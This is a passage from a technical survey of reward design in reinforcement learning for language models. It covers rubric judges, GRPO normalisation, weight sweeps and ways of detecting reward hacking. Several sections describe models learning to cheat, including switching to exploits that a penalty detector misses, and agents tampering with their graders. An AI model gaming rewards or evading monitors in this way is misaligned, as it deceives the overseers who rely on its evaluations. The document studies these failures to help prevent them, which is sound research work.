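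A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge misreads the criteria or because the rubric itself is poor. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three graders rejected.

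With the weak judge, that share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In about a third of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, in another third it credited something the answer never stated, and in the rest it accepted a loosely related point. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

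Better judging did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the three frontier models pairs of answers, one from the untrained model and one from the medical model trained with the strong judge. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised the score for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered it by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

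The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Items that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over training, the policy's success rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but can hardly list every way it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they ran each setting only once. The evidence is also consistent with the rival diagnosis that the rewards are poorly balanced, since penalties carried so little weight. They name heavier weights and added negative criteria as next steps, but have tested neither.

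In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to HealthBench's hard questions with both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but would not make it fall while the other judge's curve rises.

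They tested POW3R, a reweighting method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most among the sampled responses. With POW3R, the stronger judge's score over steps 400 to 600 was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% when the weights were unchanged. This is evidence against only one form of reweighting. Separate normalisation does the opposite, reducing the influence of the components that vary most.

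Their own remedy leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, the same ones for every response in a group, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Dropping half the criteria raised the late score to 30.1% on medical questions, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Peak scores on medical questions hardly changed, however, and in both domains the unmodified run's peak was higher than the late score with dropout. Stopping the unmodified run at its peak would therefore work better than training longer with dropout, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token.

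### Exploits that the detector misses

A developer who knows that a reward is exploitable may add a second one that penalises the model whenever a detector finds an exploit. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied what happens when the detector misses some exploits. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in a coding format that allowed several kinds of cheating, of which the detector recognised only the most common.

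Without a penalty, the model cheated in that common way on most puzzles. With a penalty, it stopped doing so entirely, but it learned to cheat in a different way, which the detector missed, on about 26% of puzzles. The size of the penalty made little difference. The measured violation rate was zero, so a multiplier would have done no better, and a developer who trusted the detector would have concluded that the model was honest.

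In a toy example of this mechanism, a very small model earns 1.0 for correctly naming the colour of a banana and a further 0.1 for each of four emphatic words, such as "actually" or "indeed". The detector flags all of them except "indeed". When training penalises flagged words, the model learns to answer that a banana is "indeed" yellow.

Ward and colleagues propose an alternative, GRAFT, which changes which neurons learn from each response and leaves the reward alone. They add two small sets of new neurons throughout the network and freeze the original parameters. Both sets are active while the model writes its training responses. A response that the detector flags updates only the second set, while any other response updates both. After training, the developer deletes the second set. Because a flag never lowers the reward, the model earns no extra reward by evading the detector.

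In the puzzle experiment, the full network cheated on up to 38% of puzzles. After the deletion, it cheated on 1.6%, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. In a version where cheating was impossible, it solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The undetected forms of cheating never became common. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model already earned its reward through the detected form, so the others added little.

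GRAFT can also fail. If the full network comes to cheat on every response, training has no honest success left to reinforce. Useful skills can end up in the sacrificial set and be removed with it, and in the toy tasks GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty did. Ward and colleagues picked settings where penalties are known to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in general. Their detectors were also simple rules, whereas a developer might well use a language model.

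### Repairing the reward

The most direct remedy is a better check. *VerIF* (2025) describes one for instruction following that uses code to verify length, format and keywords, and a language model for softer requirements such as style. Yoon and colleagues also tried a language-model judge of overall quality as a second reward. For the Tülu model, training with a strong judge produced higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but a lower constraint score (26.9 against 29.8). The comparison is biased toward the judge because the training reward used the same grading prompt as the test.

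Developers can repair a rubric's criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to fix defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a way to revise criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Revising during training suits failures that appear only as the policy learns.

A second remedy is to average several reward models, on the theory that a response which fools one may not fool the rest. This helps only as far as their errors differ. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors correlate at $\rho$, the error of an average over $n$ models has variance

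$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five models cut the variance by 40%, and adding more can never cut it by more than half. Models trained on the same preference data are likely to share biases, such as a bias toward long answers. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for this reason, ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

Some methods target one known flaw. ODIN (2024), for example, trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality and optimises the policy on quality alone. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *IR3* that such fixes leave other shortcuts in place, and propose a more general repair. They compare a model's responses before and after training and fit a new reward that explains the change. A second network breaks this reward into features that a person can inspect. The method treats a feature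 as suspect if it contributes unusually much to the scores of known hacked responses. The developer can then drop suspect features from the reward, penalise them, cap them with a multiplier, or train on responses that score well without them.

Beigi and colleagues report that the reconstructed reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true one, the suspect features identified hacked responses with over 90% precision, and the repaired models' capabilities stayed within 3% of the original. The method needs examples of the hacking to start from, so a shortcut nobody has noticed would stay in the reward. Penalising the known shortcuts could also push the policy towards the unnoticed one, as happened with Ward and colleagues' detector.

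The last remedy limits how far the policy may move from its starting model, usually through a penalty on the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Yoon and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-1.7B, where a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality of 3.98 left the constraint score at 23.0, barely above its starting value of 22.2.

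A distance limit can also fail outright when a reward model is occasionally wrong by a huge margin. Suppose the starting model gives an absurd response once in a billion times, and the reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points. A policy that gives it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 from the starting model, yet its average reward is 10 points higher, even though its other responses are no better than before.

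### When every reward is accurate

The strongest objection to the flawed-reward view is that accurate rewards can also fail. In Li and colleagues' maths experiments, models trained on the sum of two accurate checks, one for correctness and one for length, learned to guess. Testing each check separately would not have revealed a flaw in either.

A defender of the flawed-reward view can answer that the length reward did measure the wrong thing, because the designer wanted short solutions and the check accepted any short text. On that reading, a gate that rewards brevity only in correct answers is a repaired reward, and the dispute is partly about wording. But this defence calls any reward "flawed" if it misleads when combined with others, and it gives up the claim that better checks are enough.

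Lu and Jiang's results are harder for this view to explain. They trained several small models on the same rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, combined in ten different ways. In 19 of 30 runs on competition maths, one objective ended well below its peak while another improved, and 18 of those 19 runs were on one of two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. Since the rewards were the same, their flaws alone cannot determine which models lose accuracy.

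Changing how rewards are combined can also make a flawed one nearly harmless, as Li and colleagues' gate did with their deliberately broken reward for negative answers. They repeated the test with three rewards (correctness, brevity and negative answers) and included Yang and colleagues' random dropping of criteria. The gate suppressed the negative answers and kept the benefit of brevity, but with either random dropping or a plain sum, the policy exploited both auxiliary rewards. The failure of random dropping fits Yang and colleagues' own analysis, in which dropping criteria adds noise to the advantage but on average only rescales it, so the incentive remains.

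The gate worked because correctness, the reward it depended on, was sound. In Ward and colleagues' puzzles, cheating earned the task reward, so a gate on that reward would have given cheating answers every auxiliary reward too.

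## How neglect of an objective is detected

The total reward can rise whether a run is going well or failing. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the plain sum of correctness and their broken reward for negative answers, the total rose from about 0.08 to about 1.02 per answer, while the share of correct answers fell by more than half.

The average advantage in GRPO can't be used to detect a neglected reward, because the advantages in each group sum to zero whether the policy is improving on every reward or only one.

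### A separate curve for each reward

The easiest check is to plot the average of each reward separately on prompts held out of training. When Li and colleagues did this for their maths runs, the auxiliary reward rose sharply before correctness fell. A sudden jump in an easy reward is therefore a warning, even while correctness still looks stable.

The length of the warning varies by task. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared a learned reward with actual performance while training Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. When the model could raise its reward by flattering the user, the two measures rose together for a long time before they diverged. When it could do so by padding its answers, actual performance peaked early and then declined. On coding tasks, performance collapsed abruptly once the model learned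 to exploit the tests.

Plotting each reward separately reveals any that stall or fall, but not why. A flat correctness curve may mean that the policy is neglecting correctness or that the problems are too hard for it. Training a second model on correctness alone distinguishes the two explanations but requires another run. Li and colleagues' short single-reward runs can raise suspicions before joint training begins. Lu and Jiang use a covariance to estimate where each reward will move next, though it missed some large declines. Errors in a checker also distort its curve, so the correctness curve can rise because the checker accepts wrong answers.

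### Worst cases beside averages

The maths experiment in *GDPO* used a length reward with a limit of 4,000 tokens, so answers of 4,001 and 8,000 tokens both scored 0. A batch of 512 answers with five overlong ones would still have an average length reward of 0.99.

The Nvidia team recorded the length of the longest response in each batch as well as the average length reward. With GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average length reward stayed nearly perfect, but its longest response began to grow sharply after about 400 steps. With separate normalisation, the longest response kept getting shorter.

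The problem was larger outside the training data. On AIME, 10.8% of the GRPO model's answers exceeded the limit, compared with 6.5% after separate normalisation. On the easier MATH benchmark, the figures were 1.5% and 0.8%. Breaking the violation rate down by difficulty would have revealed this difference, which a single average over all prompts would have obscured.

The maximum violation in a batch tends to grow with batch size, and a single unusual response can determine it, so a high percentile is usually steadier. The maximum is also only useful when some violations can be worse than others. For a rule such as never deleting a user's files, the developer can only count violations. Even if a batch of 512 responses contains none, the true violation rate could be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level.

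### Ties between responses

Some neglect can be detected in the advantages before it shows up in the scores. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once, with a correctness reward of −1 or 1 and a speed reward equal to the number of tokens produced per pass through the network. The large jumps in the correctness reward can swamp small differences in speed, leaving many responses with nearly equal advantages.

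The *collapse ratio* measures this. For a group of $G$ responses and a small threshold $\varepsilon$, it is the share of pairs with nearly equal advantages:

$$\frac{\#\{\,i<j : |A_i - A_j| < \varepsilon\,\}}{G(G-1)/2}$$

The four answers to the question about 46 to the power of 925 form six pairs. The plain sum gives the long solution and both short guesses the same score, so three of the six pairs are tied and the collapse ratio is 50%. Separate normalisation leaves only the two guesses tied, which lowers the ratio to 17%, and that tie is harmless because the guesses are equally bad. In *LightningRL*, separate normalisation substantially lowered the ratio during training on GSM8K. Such comparisons need advantages on a similar scale, because shrinking every advantage raises the ratio by bringing the differences within more pairs under a fixed threshold.

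A low collapse ratio doesn't mean the advantages rank the responses correctly. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can receive a negative advantage because of its other scores. This happened in the earlier example with random style scores, where the collapse ratio was zero because no two advantages were equal after separate normalisation.

Hu, Jin and colleagues describe a similar problem. If every response in a group is wrong, only speed affects their ranking, and the policy learns to give wrong answers faster. To prevent this, they discard such prompts, along with those whose responses hardly differ in speed, and sample replacements. Without this filter, training eventually collapsed.

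A developer therefore also needs a measure of order. Within a group, Leng and colleagues compare each pair of passing responses with different primary rewards. They compute the share of these pairs that the auxiliary reward puts in the same order, minus the share it reverses, so 1 is full agreement and −1 is full opposition. On writing tasks, the measure ended a few hundredths above zero for a learned reward model and a few hundredths below zero for a length reward, so neither reward helped much in picking the better of two acceptable texts. On right-or-wrong tasks, all passing responses receive the same primary reward, so the measure is undefined. Applying the same calculation to the final advantages, over all responses, would catch the error in the style example.

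### The weight a reward really has

Another useful quantity to plot is a component's *effective weight*, which is its nominal weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group and divided by the total reward's standard deviation within the group. Any run that logs each reward separately already has the data to compute it.

In Girgis and colleagues' grid simulation, the effective weights explained behaviour that the nominal weights could not. When the team summed the scores first, a penalty of only 0.01 for touching lava cut lava contact almost to its minimum. Adding a battery penalty changed nothing. When the team used multipliers instead of fixed weights, the effective weights were larger and noisier than the multipliers. In that setup, the goal and the lava penalty swapped places in importance about 150,000 steps into training.

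*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) works out an extreme case in which the model has no answer key. The model earns 1 for agreeing with the majority of its group, plus a small bonus. If the whole group agrees, only the bonus varies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's coefficient and gives the bonus an effective weight of about 1, however small the coefficient is. The group may also have agreed on a wrong answer.

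Li and colleagues point out that the same thing happens on hard prompts. If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the effective weights are 0.99 and 0.11 in a group where half the answers are correct and half are short, independently of each other. In a group with no correct answers, they are 0 and 1. The average over the whole batch can look reasonable even when only brevity affects training on the hard prompts, so it is better to plot effective weights separately for groups with and without a correct answer.

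A reward component with a constant value drops out of the advantage, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) also proves, so an effective weight of zero can mean either that every response earns the component or that none does. Only the component's average score distinguishes the two cases.

Effective weights also miss conflicts between rewards. In *MO-GRPO*'s three-response example, the second reward has a small but positive effective weight of 0.15, even though its correlation with the advantage is −0.93. A developer who suspects a conflict can check for one by computing that correlation directly.

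### A test that training never rewards

All the checks described so far use the training rewards, so they can't detect a reward that measures the wrong thing. Detecting one requires a separate test, such as the outside quality rating and the stronger judge that revealed the declines in the work on checkable instructions and on rubrics.

A single outside score is not enough to detect neglect when there are several objectives. In the tool-calling experiment, the model trained using GRPO without the standard deviation never learned the required format, but a final test of accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

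The test also has to be large enough. Verma reports that the ranking from an evaluation on 36 samples changed when the evaluation was expanded to 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500, so a small test cannot confirm most of the differences between methods in this field. A developer who chooses weights or checkpoints by the test score is also fitting the model to that test, and needs a separate test for the final check.

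### Looking for exploits directly

Beigi, Jin and colleagues' auditing method trains two models against each other. A language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model without being detected. A small classifier, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate whether each response is genuine. The Auditor's training examples of exploits are Hacker responses that score higher than the response people preferred but differ from the rejected response in an unusual direction.

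In a test of the Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, the reward model gave the two groups nearly the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 for the genuine responses and 0.34 for the exploits, and the Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21.

The Auditor's overall accuracy is less clear. The paper reports an average AUC of 0.82, which is the chance that the Auditor rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response (0.5 is guessing). It also reports that the Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. A detector with those error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.85, so the AUC and the error rates can't describe the same responses.

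Even the better error rates would produce many false alarms when exploits are rare. If 1% of responses contained exploits, only about one flag in seven would be correct at the coding error rates. An Auditor trained on flattery or padding also did little better than guessing on code exploits, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.55 respectively. The method has to read the activations of a learned reward model, so it cannot audit a program that checks answers or counts tokens.

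The reward reconstruction in *IR³* needs only responses from before and after training. A network learns to tell the trained model's response apart from four by the original model, and its score serves as the estimated reward. The part of that score due to suspect features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as response length.

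Across five reward models, the estimate's rank correlation with the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the paper's headline figure is the highest of these. The method works only after training has finished and needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack.

Reading sampled responses needs no such preparation. Anyone who had read a few of Qwen3's answers would have noticed that they were eight or nine tokens long. Rare failures are harder to find this way. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, a person who reads 50 has a 61% chance of seeing none.

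Language models can review far more output than people can, but their accuracy depends on the material. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of contest programming problems, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and had no known misses on unambiguous problems. The paper warns that judging larger code bases is probably much harder, and cites earlier work in which judges did substantially worse on real software repositories.

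*BenchShield* (2026) found much worse results for agents, which take many steps on a computer. A model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, and its accuracy of 36.4% was worse than chance. The evidence it lacked was in the grader's source code and the records of how the outcome came about. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the judges also receive file traces, calls to the evaluator and recomputed test scores. They classified between 21% and 76% of runs as reward hacking, depending on the agent.

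*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined why judges fail. Successful detections usually quoted specific code, such as a hard-coded answer. Judges missed exploits when the user in the transcript seemed satisfied, when the agent sounded aware of what it was doing, or when they mistook a deliberately empty solution for poor engineering. Only 3.5% of honest transcripts were wrongly flagged by all the judges, but a single judge could have a much higher false-alarm rate.

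A detector works best as a monitor if its output is not used in the reward. Ward and colleagues' puzzles showed that a model penalised by a detector can switch to exploits that the detector misses.

### Matching failures to signals

| Failure | Signal that shows it first |
|---|---|
| An easy reward takes over | Its held-out curve jumps before correctness falls |
| A reward counts for less than the designer intended | Effective weight, split by type of group |
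| Different responses get the same advantage | Collapse ratio |
| Worse responses get higher advantages | Agreement between the order of the advantages and the primary reward |
| Rare, severe violations under a good average | Longest or worst response in each batch |
| A checker accepts bad answers | A separate test that training never rewards |
| An agent tampers with its evaluation | Grader records and recomputed scores, read with the transcript |

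## Does rescaling or reweighting protect the harder objective?

If a model's correctness score drops when it is also trained on an easier reward, a developer can try putting the rewards on a common scale or giving the easier one a smaller weight. Researchers who have tried these simple fixes report conflicting results.

If unequal scales cause the neglect, rescaling should give the designer's weights their intended effect. Halving the weight on brevity should then make responses somewhat longer and more accurate. Normalising each reward separately should help most where the rewards' spreads differ widely. If the neglect arises because one reward is harder to earn, reducing the weight on the easy reward only makes the policy learn it more slowly, and the outcome depends on how often the policy can earn the hard reward and how often one response can earn both.

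Nvidia's *GDPO* argues for normalising each reward separately, but it also warns that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises the easy one whatever the weights.

### Two weight sweeps

The warning comes from an experiment in which the team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on rewards for correct answers and for answers within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight in steps. Before this training, the model answered 55.4% of AIME problems correctly and exceeded the token limit 85.6% of the time.

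| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO overlong | GDPO accuracy | GDPO overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Only cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference. The Nvidia team concludes that weights do not reliably set priorities between rewards of very different difficulty.

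The accuracy results are more favorable to reweighting. GRPO gained about a point each time the length reward's weight was cut and reached 53.3%, the same as with the length reward gated on correctness at full weight. The gated run had 29.2% overlong answers, six times as many as the reweighted run. A point on AIME is only about five of the 480 sampled answers, so the individual gains mean little, but GRPO's accuracy rose with every cut. Accuracy was also at little risk in this study. Averaged over five benchmarks, it never fell below 67.8% at any weight, compared with 68.0% for the untrained model.

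Adding the gate made the weight more useful. As the weight on the gated length reward fell from 1 to 0.25, GRPO's share of overlong responses on AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2%, and its accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.8%. GDPO's overlong share rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first cut and then barely changed, and its accuracy was 57.7% at both 1 and 0.25.

Li and colleagues found that lowering the auxiliary weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with their flawed sign check, which rewards any negative final answer, at auxiliary weights from 0.5 down to 0.1. Every run ended with nearly all answers negative and only 2% to 3% of them correct, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. They also tested the lowest auxiliary weight, 0.1 with 0.9 for correctness, on both model sizes and both auxiliary rewards. The table gives pass@4 for each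 case.

| Pass@4 | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Sign check, 1.7B | Sign check, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |

The 0.9/0.1 split worked in one case out of four. With the sign check, the 4B model kept nearly all its accuracy, while the 1.7B model lost nearly all of it. But the larger model was not always safer. When Li and colleagues trained with the smaller of the two rewards instead of a sum, the 1.7B model scored 0.387 on the sign-check task and the 4B model scored 0.051.

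Weights can still have a strong effect. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, Lu and Jiang raised the weight on their helpfulness proxy, a word count capped at 150, from 0.33 to 0.45 and then 0.55. Helpfulness rose from 0.715 to 0.954 and then 0.993, while instruction following fell from 0.693 to 0.626 and then 0.612. A designer can therefore readily increase an easy reward by giving it more weight. None of Lu and Jiang's fixed settings gave instruction following more than 35% of the weight, so the test did not show whether a larger weight would raise the harder reward.

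### How normalisation erases a weight

The arithmetic of GRPO explains part of this failure. Take a hard problem on which all four sampled answers are wrong, two of them short and two long, and let brevity have weight $w$. The correctness term is zero for everyone, so the scores are $w, w, 0, 0$. Their mean is $w/2$ and their standard deviation is also $w/2$, which gives

$$A_{\text{short}} = \frac{w - w/2}{w/2} = +1, \qquad A_{\text{long}} = \frac{0 - w/2}{w/2} = -1$$

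The weight cancels, so a brevity weight of 0.001 trains the policy on this group exactly as strongly as a weight of 1. In general, if $K$ of $n$ wrong answers are short, each short one gets a normalized advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$ and each long one gets $-\sqrt{K/(n-K)}$.

If only one of eight wrong answers is short, that guess therefore gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer in a group with no short ones. The weight favors correct answers over short ones only when both appear in the same group. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a group of one long correct answer, one short guess and six long wrong answers gives the correct answer 2.63 and the guess −0.08.

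On the problems that Li and colleagues chose, such cases were rare at first. The untrained models' answers were correct 6.8% (1.7B) and 4.8% (4B) of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, about 57% and 67% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer. The true shares are higher because some problems are much harder than others.

Two changes to the formula would preserve the weight. Dr.GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the four answers get $\pm w/2$. GDPO normalises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards, which gives $\pm w$. Neither change adds information about correctness to the group, so the update still rewards only brevity there, though less strongly.

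Whether lowering the weight on the easy reward is enough to protect the hard one depends on how often the hard action succeeds. In the three-action model of Li and colleagues, suppose that no response can earn both rewards, that the easy action always earns $w_A$, and that the hard action earns $w_P$ with probability $\rho$. Dr.GRPO then settles on the hard action only when $w_A/w_P < \rho$. For GRPO, Li and colleagues computed the largest safe ratio numerically, using groups of eight and two starting policies, one that mostly chose the hard action and one that mostly chose the easy action.

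| Success rate of the hard action | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, mostly hard at first | GRPO, mostly easy at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any auxiliary weight smaller than the primary weight is safe, and 0 means that even an auxiliary weight 1,000 times smaller fails. GRPO tolerates more auxiliary weight than Dr.GRPO on tasks the policy usually solves, but less on hard tasks. At a success rate of 0.2 or below, GRPO failed from both starting points. A training set mixes easy and hard problems, so a single weight has to work for the hardest of them.

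In the 0.9/0.1 split, the smaller weight is 0.11 times the larger. Both Qwen models had success rates below 11% before training and well above it after training on correctness alone (31% and 50%). The outcome of training with such a split may depend on whether the model learns to solve the problems before it learns the shortcut. That could explain why the 4B model, which learns more from correctness training, didn't fall into the shortcut with the sign check. It doesn't explain why the same model, with the same reward weights, did so with brevity.

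Li and colleagues tested unequal weights only with ordinary GRPO, where the weight can vanish. Their runs with Dr.GRPO and with separate normalisation weighted the two rewards equally. Nobody has shown what a small weight does on their hard problems under a formula that preserves the weight.

### Separate normalisation in other hands

With equal weights, separate normalisation did no better than the plain sum on these maths problems. With the brevity reward, the models scored 0.151 and 0.217 and gave nine-token answers. In program synthesis with a reward for speed, they scored 0.148 and 0.372, slightly above the plain sum but below the untrained models' 0.176 and 0.459. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was between 0.26 and 0.29 with normalisation, with answers of six to eight tokens, compared with above 0.55 under the plain sum.

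These rewards were all worth 0 or 1, so a supporter of the scale argument could fairly say there was little to rescale. Normalisation still shifted the balance in the wrong direction, away from correctness. Before training, the 1.7B model gave short answers even less often than correct ones, so the brevity reward had a smaller standard deviation (0.15 against 0.25). The plain sum therefore gave correctness about 1.6 times the influence of brevity, and equalising the spreads removed that difference. Because rare behaviours have a small spread, normalising each reward separately amplifies them, including a shortcut that the policy has only just found.

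Li and colleagues also simulated when this amplification is harmful, using a three-action model in which the hard action succeeded 90% of the time and groups had eight responses. When the overlap was 10%, meaning a response could earn both rewards 10% of the time, separate normalisation picked the easy action, and did so faster than GRPO (about 7,200 updates compared with 10,200). At 20% overlap, it kept the hard action while GRPO still lost it, because once many correct answers are also short, brevity no longer distinguishes the guesses. The switch came at 18%. Above that, the result still depended on the starting policy, and when the hard action succeeded 75% of the time or less, separate normalisation was not safe at any overlap up to 60%.

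Hu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on coding, where the rewards conflict less. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven weighted rewards and averaged the share of problems solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% |
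| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% |

For models of up to 3 billion parameters, the methods are indistinguishable. This is also not a demanding test, because the easy rewards are steps towards the hard one. A program must have valid syntax, compile and run before it can pass the tests, and only programs that pass receive the speed reward. The comparison may also be flawed. Hu and colleagues' notation includes each weight in its reward, and normalising such a reward cancels the weight. A GDPO run built that way would have given format (weight 0.05) the same influence as passing every test (0.60).

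### Nine algorithms and two base models

To see whether a better way of combining the objectives would help, Lu and Jiang tested nine established methods on MATH-500, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Five work on the rewards: equal fixed weights, a multiplier method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation (which concentrates on whichever objective is furthest behind), PAMA, and the gradient-based dynamic weights from earlier work by Lu and colleagues. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) compute a gradient for each objective and differ in how they merge the gradients.

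On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine methods gained clarity and conciseness but lost accuracy, which fell at least 0.10 from its peak with each method and 0.42 with MGDA. The ninth, PAMA, failed to learn anything. The multiplier and Tchebycheff methods ended with the best accuracy of the nine, 0.44, but their answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, which scored 0.42.

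On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same procedure produced the opposite result. Seven of the nine, and COVER, improved all three objectives. PAMA failed again, and accuracy under equal fixed weights fell 0.20 from its peak as answers shrank to about 210 tokens. Reweighting no longer protected accuracy better than equal weights when Lu and Jiang switched the training algorithm from REINFORCE to GRPO, because equal weights then kept accuracy at 0.62.

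These comparisons rely on curves from single runs, and COVER's loss of only 0.04 on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base looks lucky compared with the losses of 0.10 to 0.17 in its three-seed averages. The test for a serious decline also depends on a cut-off of 15% of an objective's range. Lu and Jiang placed it in a gap in their own data, between the losses from training on accuracy alone (at most 11% of the range) and those from joint training (23% to 45%).

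The split between model families held at larger sizes. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. High starting accuracy didn't prevent a loss, since Ministral began with the highest and lost the most.

Lu and Jiang explain the difference by the geometry of the training problem. They look for a constant $\mu > 0$ such that

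$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla_\theta V \rVert^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

where $V$ is the expected total score and $V^*$ the best achievable one. If such a $\mu$ exists, the gradient can vanish only at the best policy. If not, training can stall at a mediocre policy that collects the easy rewards. They derive a value of $\mu$ that is large when three things hold: the policy already gives the best response a high probability, that response has a high total score, and the gradients from its tokens reinforce one another. A model that lacks these properties may get stuck where another improves.

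The explanation is hard to apply to real models because it depends on the probability of one complete response. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, a 200-token response would have a probability below one in a billion. Unless the other factors are enormous, the derived $\mu$ is then negative and gives no guarantee for any of these models. Lu and Jiang also acknowledge that a good $\mu$ only ensures that the total improves, which can happen while accuracy falls.

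A simpler explanation may be the conciseness reward, which compares each answer with the average length of all answers so far. Qwen3-8B's answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to about 650, so a full solution could still count as concise for much of training. The other large models ended at about 100 tokens, too short for many worked solutions. The protection would then depend on how often an answer could earn both the accuracy and conciseness rewards, not on the algorithm.

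### What could reconcile the results

The two weight sweeps differed in almost everything that the difficulty argument says should matter.

| | Li and colleagues, Qwen3 | *GDPO*, DeepSeek-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 5–7% | 55% on AIME, 94% on MATH |
| Longest answer allowed in training | 512 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Length that earns the reward | under 200 tokens | up to 4,000 tokens |
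| Untrained answers within that length | 1–2% | 14% on AIME, 74% on MATH |

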